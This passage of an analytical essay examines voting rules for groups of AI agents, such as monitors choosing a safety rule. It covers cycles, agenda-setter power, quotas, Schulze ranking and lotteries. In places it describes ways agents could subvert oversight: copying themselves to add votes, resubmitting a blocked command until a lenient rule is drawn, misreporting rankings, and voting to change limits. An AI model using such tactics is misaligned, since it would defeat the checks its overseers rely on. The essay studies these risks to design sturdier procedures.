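Unlike legislators, software agents can copy themselves between votes, as many times as their operators allow. Suppose Monitor 2 makes two copies of itself, and all three vote. Three of the five voters now rank the versions X, Y, Z, W, so X beats every other version. With enough rounds, the setter gets W only if W is the default, and every other default leads to X. If most of the five agents could also make proposals, the group would adopt X from any default, and the result would depend on which monitor had made copies.

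Groups can also shrink. In the experiments by Niranjani and colleagues, an overseer program removed the agent with the lowest contribution or wealth at regular intervals, until two of the six remained. A majority that passed a rule early in the game might therefore no longer exist when an agent proposed to repeal it. Once only two agents remained, either could block any change the other proposed, because an amendment needed more YEA than NAY votes.

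Rehm's agents could vote to expel one another. If the test before the vote had removed any agents, the ballot named them, and in the baseline runs the agents passed only 6 of 366 such laws (1.6 per cent). They passed 7 of 98 laws (7.1 per cent) that could expel members but had not done so in the test. With reasoning switched on, the two rates rose to 12.9 and 55.6 per cent in one of the games. A sophisticated voter in such a group would have to consider how a law would change the next vote as well as whether it liked the law. The models of successive proposals do not cover this.

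We know little about how copies of a single model behave as voters. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found that discussion made mixed groups more accurate, but not groups of copies. They did not measure whether the copies kept the same preferences when they received different messages.

### What experiments with groups of agents have tested

Several experiments let groups of language-model agents deliberate or vote over many rounds, but the experiments differ in what the agents decide and what ends the process.

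| Study | What the agents decide | What ends the process | What the researchers vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niranjani and colleagues | Rules for a game | A fixed number of turns | Game, source of the rules, payoffs |
| Rehm | Laws for a fishery | At most 12 rounds | Model, game, reasoning, who can pass laws |
| Cho and colleagues | A division of goods, or a predicted film rating | Ten rounds | Voting rule |
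| Berdoz and colleagues | A number | A two-thirds vote to stop, or 50 rounds | Model, group size, wording, malicious agents |
| Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues | An estimate, rating or forecast | Agreement, or ten rounds | Task, mix of models |
| Anthis and colleagues | A policy text or a budget | A separate agent that writes the policy | Instructions, speaking order, model |

None of these experiments tests for majority cycles or start-dependence, or varies the order of proposals. Anthis and colleagues come closest, randomising the order in which agents spoke when dividing a budget among four priorities. Across 5,947 deliberations, the final budget was closer to the wishes of agents who spoke later. But the agents were sending messages to the agent that drafted the budget, not voting on successive proposals.

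Niranjani and colleagues scored each run for productivity, survival and lack of harm, with a maximum score of about 0.60. In the game where agents contribute to a common pool, self-written rules scored 0.376 on average and the optimisation program's rules scored 0.472. When the researchers changed the payoffs so that contributing destroyed value, self-written rules did better (0.536 against 0.477) because the program's rules still required agents to contribute everything. The self-written constitutions all started out blank, so we cannot tell from the scores whether a different first text would have led to different rules.

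In *RoundTable*, three agents divide goods. Any division loses to another that benefits two agents at the third's expense, so majority voting could cycle. Yet under majority voting the group kept its previous decision in 71 per cent of rounds. After ten rounds, the worst-off agent's payoff averaged 64 per cent of the best-off agent's, so pairs of agents were not usually taking everything from the third.

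This is weak evidence of stability. Each agent voted for one option from a ballot containing the previous decision and the agents' new proposals, so votes could easily split without giving any option a majority. When Cho and colleagues required unanimity, the group kept its previous decision in 93 per cent of rounds. The agents may have kept many divisions because they failed to agree on a replacement, even though a majority would have preferred one to the existing division in a head-to-head vote.

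Frequent change is just as hard to interpret. In *LLM Economist* (2025), simulated workers elect one worker each year to set taxes. With 100 agents, the leader changed almost every year. This could reflect a majority cycle, but the candidates' tax plans and the workers' circumstances may also have changed between elections. With three agents, two kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off. Their lasting alliance prevented the instability that three self-interested voters could have produced.

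### Two explanations for quick agreement

Some groups of agents agree almost at once. Anthis and colleagues ran 1,000 deliberations in which agents represented simulated people with different backgrounds and discussed how to govern swarms of AI agents. A separate agent revised the draft policy after each round, and it ended every deliberation at the earliest possible round because the others had already agreed. Cycles should be rare if agents really share preferences to this extent. But if they are only going along with one another, we can't infer much from their agreement about how they would vote when something important to them was at stake.

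The first explanation fits the task. A general policy statement can include something for everyone, and the simulated people were easily satisfied with the texts. The researchers therefore switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another. The budgets produced more varied results and a greater risk of dissatisfaction.

But the budgets also provided evidence that some agents were going along with others. Agents told to be less cooperative or to write longer messages had more influence on the result, which is what we would expect if cooperative agents give way. A group might therefore agree just as quickly on a different budget if its members were told to argue differently.

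Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' experiments show that agents can change their minds for good reasons. When the models estimated the number of disks in a jar from a photograph, discussion made their private estimates more accurate. Seeing one another's estimates without discussion helped less. For all 14 photographs, the private estimates after discussion were at least as accurate as the agreed ones, so the models weren't just repeating what the group had decided. Their ratings of papers also became more accurate, but these ratings mostly matched the agreed value. In both tasks the models had instructions to try to reach a consensus, so it is hard to tell whether they were persuaded or were following instructions.

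If the agents in Berdoz and colleagues' study had a general tendency to go along, they should also have found their task easy. Their only goal was to agree on one of the numbers they had started with, and they had no stake in which. Yet only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs without malicious agents succeeded, and most of the others ran out of time. Success fell from 46.6 per cent with four agents to 33.3 per cent with 16. The failures may reflect poor coordination rather than resistance, because the models were small and the larger one did much better. The model with 14 billion parameters succeeded in 67.4 per cent of runs, compared with 15.8 per cent for the one with 8 billion. Rehm's baseline agents are better evidence that models don't approve whatever someone proposes, because they rejected about three-quarters of the laws put to them.

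A group can also look united because no agent proposes the version that would divide it. In 30 runs, Niranjani and colleagues' agents never proposed a rule for punishing other players, although the optimisation program found one that worked well. The researchers suggest that groups are reluctant to adopt sanctions against their own members. Not all groups are, since about a fifth of the baseline proposals in Rehm's fishery would have allowed expulsions. But where this reluctance exists, a text may remain in place only because no agent has proposed the alternative most likely to defeat it.

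To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could give agents conflicting goals and ask each one privately to rank a fixed set of versions before and after discussion. If the rankings agreed beforehand, the agents shared preferences. If they agreed only afterwards, the researcher could check whether the change persisted in a new conversation without the other agents' messages.

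## Rules that stop cycling and what each gives up

A designer who suspects that a group's preferences form a cycle can change the rules so that voting ends, but the result then usually depends more on the initial default, the order of proposals, or whoever decides what comes to a vote.

### Requiring more votes

One option is to require more votes for each replacement. Suppose five monitors choose among four versions, A, B, C and D, and a proposal needs four votes to pass. A full cycle needs four successful votes: A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A. Each has at most one opponent, so at least one of the five monitors must support all four. No consistent ranking can include all four preferences, so the cycle cannot occur.

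The same argument works for any quota of q votes out of n, where q is less than n. Each successful vote has at most n − q opponents, so it takes at least n/(n − q) votes, rounded up, before every voter has opposed at least one. This minimum is the quota's Nakamura number. Kenjiro Nakamura proved in 1979 that a group always has an unbeaten version if there are fewer versions than this number. With that many or more, some combination of rankings leaves every version beaten.

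| Votes required | Nakamura number | Most versions with no risk of a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 of 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 of 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 of 9 | 5 | 4 |

In a group of nine, a two-thirds quota is no better at preventing cycles than a simple majority. A text with 20 optional clauses has more than a million possible versions, so in a group of a million voters or fewer, only a unanimity requirement rules out cycles.

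A higher quota also makes more versions impossible to replace. If each of five monitors were equally likely to prefer the proposal or the default, a proposal would pass half the time under simple majority rule, but only 19 per cent of the time if it needed four votes. For three monitors, the only stricter quota is unanimity. All three agree only that Z is better than W, so X, Y and Z each stay in force if the process starts there. If the setter makes all the proposals, W stays too, because the setter prefers it to Z, so the initial version is never replaced.

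The quota can also depend on the proposal. Suppose two votes are enough to make the monitors' rule stricter, but making it more lenient takes all three. The versions, from most lenient to strictest, are W, X, Z and Y. W can no longer replace X, and X can no longer replace Y, because each change would make the rule more lenient and has only two votes in favour. If the monitors are myopic and any of them may propose, they now end with Y from every start. With the two quotas reversed, they end with Z from every start. The cycle disappears in both cases, but the designer has in effect chosen the outcome by deciding which kind of change is easier.

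### No second hearing for a defeated version

A designer could also bar any version that has lost a vote, including a default that a proposal has replaced. Each vote then removes one version, so a process with N versions ends after at most N − 1 votes.

With myopic voters, the order of proposals decides the result, just as it did with a fixed list. If the monitors start from Z and every other version is proposed, Z cannot win, because it would have to beat all the others. The same is true of any starting version when there is no Condorcet winner, so whoever chooses the starting version can eliminate a version by starting from it.

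The ban does not restrain a setter that chooses its proposals in real time and can stop whenever it likes. Starting from Z, it can propose W immediately. If sophisticated monitors rejected W, the setter would propose X next, and they would pass X because rejecting it would lead to Y. Monitors 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so they accept W.

Software also needs a way to tell whether two versions are the same. If it compares only the wording, an agent can bring back a defeated rule by rephrasing it.

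Bernheim and colleagues studied a related ban on reopening items a group has already passed. In their model of legislators who each want a project, the final list of projects benefits no more than a bare majority with this ban. If the group also requires more than a simple majority, the list benefits only a minority, which shrinks as the quota rises.

### A final vote against the original default

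Under a backward agenda, the version that wins the earlier rounds must beat the original default in a final vote, so the group never replaces the default with a version that most members like less.

Sophisticated voters anticipate the final vote from the first round. Bernheim and colleagues prove that we can analyse the earlier rounds by replacing each version with the one that would win if it went to the final vote. Suppose the original default is Z. Only Y beats Z, so W or X would lose the final vote even if provisionally adopted, and in every round the monitors are in effect choosing between Y and Z. The setter gets Y, its third choice, whereas three rounds without a final vote would have given it W.

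A final vote limits a setter to what it could get in a single round, however many rounds there are. Every version that can survive the final vote, other than the original default, beats that default. The setter can therefore move straight to its favourite among them and has no reason to move again. The outcomes from W, X, Y and Z are W, W, X and Y respectively, so the result again depends on the starting version. The protection is also incomplete, because the monitors still move from X to W even though all three prefer Z to W.

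A final vote against the original shared rule, which had no exceptions, greatly changes the outcome for the five coding agents that each wanted one. Without this vote, Agent 5, which proposed last, usually got the only exception. With it, a list containing only Agent 5's exception would lose by four votes to one, because a list now needs at least three exceptions to win. The least burdensome such list has exceptions for Agents 1, 2 and 3, and these three prefer it to any other list that could survive the final vote. It is therefore a Condorcet winner among the possible outcomes, and by the earlier theorem the group adopts it if any of the three has a turn to propose. Each of them gains 34 minutes a day and the other two agents each lose 26, so the group gains 50 minutes in total instead of losing 5.

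### Restraining the last proposer

Other rules affect how much power the last proposer has. *Voting with Random Proposers* shows that drawing proposers at random can weaken this power when preferences are single-peaked. Bernheim and colleagues report that a higher quota does little to weaken it. They also report that if an agent may combine a proposal with a motion to end the process, the last proposer's power often passes to the first proposer. If the group can amend each proposal before it faces the default, the last proposer loses its special power, but the result may still benefit only a few. Restricting new business near the end makes the group more likely to do nothing.

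*Channeling the final say in politics* (Gersbach, Imhof and Tejada, 2019) uses the order of proposers to protect a minority. A group must decide whether to carry out a project that benefits a minority and harms the majority. A member of the minority proposes first, and this proposal replaces the default without a vote. A member of the majority then makes a counter-proposal, and the group votes once between the two. Proposals may include transfers between members, but the two proposers must receive the same transfer, and no member may receive less than they do.

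Suppose seven agents vote on a shared tool that would save three of them 3 hours of computing time each and add 1 hour for each of the other four. The tool would save the group 5 hours in total, but a simple majority would reject it.

Under the procedure of Gersbach and colleagues, one of the three agents that benefit from the tool can propose it together with transfers. That agent and the second proposer would each give up 6 hours, and the three other agents that lose from the tool would receive 4 hours each. This would leave the second proposer 7 hours worse off, so it makes a counter-proposal. To win a vote for dropping the tool, it would have to give up at least 1.2 hours to compensate some of the agents that benefit. Keeping the tool but cancelling all the transfers would leave it only 1 hour worse off, so it proposes that and the group accepts. Two of the four votes in favour come from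 indifferent agents, so the result depends on the assumption that such agents support the counter-proposal.

The procedure can make mistakes in small groups. With seven agents, if the tool saved each of the three who benefit only 2 hours, the group would gain 2 hours overall, but the second proposer would give up 0.8 hours to stop it. The procedure adopts the tool only if it saves each beneficiary at least 2.5 hours, although anything above 1.33 hours would benefit the group. With 101 agents, 50 of whom benefit, these thresholds are 1.06 and 1.02 hours.

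This procedure always stops after one vote, but it covers only a yes-or-no decision, not a choice among four versions, as with the monitors' rule. The agents must also have something they can transfer, and the designer must know who gains and who loses so that the minority proposes first.

### Ranking all versions at once

Agents can avoid successive rounds by ranking all the versions and using a formula to pick one. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of people. The agents write candidate statements and rank them, and the software picks a winner by the Schulze method.

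Suppose nine monitors are choosing among X, Y and Z. Four rank them X, Y, Z, two rank them Y, Z, X, and three rank them Z, X, Y. X beats Y by seven votes to two, Y beats Z by six to three, and Z beats X by five to four. The Schulze method resolves this cycle in three steps:

1. It finds every chain of majority wins from one version to another.
2. It gives each chain the strength of its weakest win, measured here by the number of votes for the winner.
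3. It places one version ahead of another if its strongest chain to that version is stronger than the strongest chain back.

The chain from X through Y to Z has a strength of 6, while Z's direct win over X has a strength of 5, so X finishes ahead of Z. X also finishes ahead of Y, by 7 to 5, so it wins. In this case the method overrides the narrowest majority in the cycle, which is Z's win over X.

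It helps the original three monitors less. All three prefer Z to W, so Z finishes ahead of W, but X, Y and Z tie because every vote among them is two to one. A tie-breaking rule then decides the outcome.

### Drawing the winner by lottery

A maximal lottery gives each version a probability and draws the winner at random. It sets the probabilities so that the drawn version's expected margin in a vote against any fixed rival is never negative. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets a probability of 1. For the three monitors, X, Y and Z each get one third and W gets zero.

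In the example with nine monitors, the winning margins are 5 for X over Y, 3 for Y over Z and 1 for Z over X. The lottery gives each version a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so Z gets five ninths, X three ninths and Y one ninth. Z is therefore the most likely winner, whereas the Schulze method chooses X. Neither method depends on the order of votes.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, propose training language models to approximate maximal lotteries. They argue that when people's preferences form a cycle, the standard training method tends to make a model favour one answer arbitrarily, whereas a lottery reflects the disagreement.

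Varied answers may be acceptable in a chatbot, but drawing a safety rule at random causes problems. If the software drew a new rule for every command, a coding agent could resubmit a blocked command until it got the rule it wanted. In five attempts, it would have an 87 per cent chance of drawing X at least once and so needing only a second monitor's approval. A single draw for all commands would prevent this, but two of the three monitors would always prefer some other version to the one drawn, so the draw must be final or the cycle can start again. The designer must also be willing to accept any version that could be drawn, because a lottery cannot guarantee the safest one.

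### Who controls the list

Under both methods, the result doesn't depend on order or on any initial default, but it does depend on which versions are on the list. If someone removes Y from the monitors' list, Z beats every other remaining version. Y does so if they remove X instead. Removing Z leaves W, X and Y in a cycle, so a maximal lottery would give W a one-third chance instead of none. A setter that could remove both Y and Z would get W for certain.

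Under either method, a version and its near-copies together have no better chance of winning than the version would alone, as long as every voter ranks them next to one another. Agents can still change the result by adding a version that differs in substance or by misreporting their rankings. In the example with nine monitors, the two that rank Y, Z, X could claim to rank Z, Y, X. Z would then beat both other versions by five votes to four, and those two monitors would get their second choice instead of their last.

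Keeping the list of statements open, as HABERMOLT does, can bring back some of the old problems. The platform has no automatic stopping rule and recalculates the winner whenever an agent adds a statement. Until the other agents revise their rankings, the software places the new statement at the median position in each. Low and colleagues regard this as an unbiased starting point, but it can favour the new statement when preferences form a cycle. Suppose five agents rank five statements so that each statement holds each place once. If the new statement enters every ranking in third place and pushes the lower ones down, it beats every older statement by three votes to two and wins before any agent has considered it.

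Low and colleagues also worried that agents would write statements to win rather than to represent their users. In 10 deliberations, they compared the platform's winning statements with those from nine other methods, and two language models judged how well each statement represented the agents. The platform's winners beat a statement written in a single model call in 62 per cent of one judge's clear verdicts and 93 per cent of the other's. Methods that separated writing from ranking won at most 42 per cent. However, the platform's statements had developed over weeks, and the test included no agents trying to manipulate the list.

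### Voting on the voting rule

All these remedies can fail if the agents can amend them. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, studies this problem in decentralised autonomous organisations, which make collective decisions through programs on a blockchain. Their members can often vote to change the voting rule itself. Gafni calls a rule self-maintaining if no motion to replace it would pass under that rule. In his basic model, agents prefer whichever rule lets them get their way most often and ignore what it might lead to later.

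Suppose five agents require four votes to pass anything, and each is equally likely to support or oppose any future proposal. Each then gets its way 62.5 per cent of the time. A quota of three votes would raise this to 68.75 per cent, so all five vote to lower the quota. Three of them can then do better by excluding the other two, since majority voting among three gives each its way 75 per cent of the time.

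Gafni proves that further votes can lead from there to a dictatorship if indifferent agents may vote for a change. If indifferent agents always vote to keep the current rule, a group of three keeps majority voting. Larger groups can be stable when agents also care about making correct decisions, but the stable size falls as individual agents become more accurate, presumably because each has less to gain from the others' judgement.

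Gafni doubts that a separate, higher quota for changing the voting rule is a sufficient safeguard, because ordinary motions can also shift power. A motion to pay interest on voting tokens, for example, gives the largest holders more votes without changing the quota. Among AI agents, a proposal to run extra copies of one monitor would have a similar effect. Gafni cites research that found a shift in the balance of voting power shortly before more than 14 per cent of motions in these organisations.

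The same problem affects a limit on the number of rounds. If two monitors can vote to add a round, no round is known to be the last, and the setter can no longer count on getting W from Y or Z. A designer can make the limit credible by keeping it in software that the agents cannot edit, but whoever chooses the limit gains power over the result. It is therefore safer if a person chooses it before anyone knows the initial default or the monitors' rankings, and changes it only between decisions. The setter should have no say in it.

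The table compares these rules with a known limit on rounds.

| Rule | Does it stop? | Does order matter? | Does the start matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known limit, one setter | Yes | The setter chooses the order | Not in a manipulable problem with enough rounds; otherwise it can |
| Higher quota | Yes, with fewer versions than the Nakamura number | It can | Yes, often more than under simple majority |
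| No second hearing | Yes, after at most N − 1 votes | Yes | Yes, if the order is fixed |
| Final vote against the original default | Yes, if the earlier rounds are limited | It can | Yes |
| Minority proposes, majority counters | Yes, after one vote | Yes, the minority must go first | Not directly, since the first proposal replaces the default |
| Schulze method | Yes, once the list closes | No, unless order breaks ties | No, unless the default breaks ties |
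| Maximal lottery | Yes, if the list closes and the draw is final | No | No |
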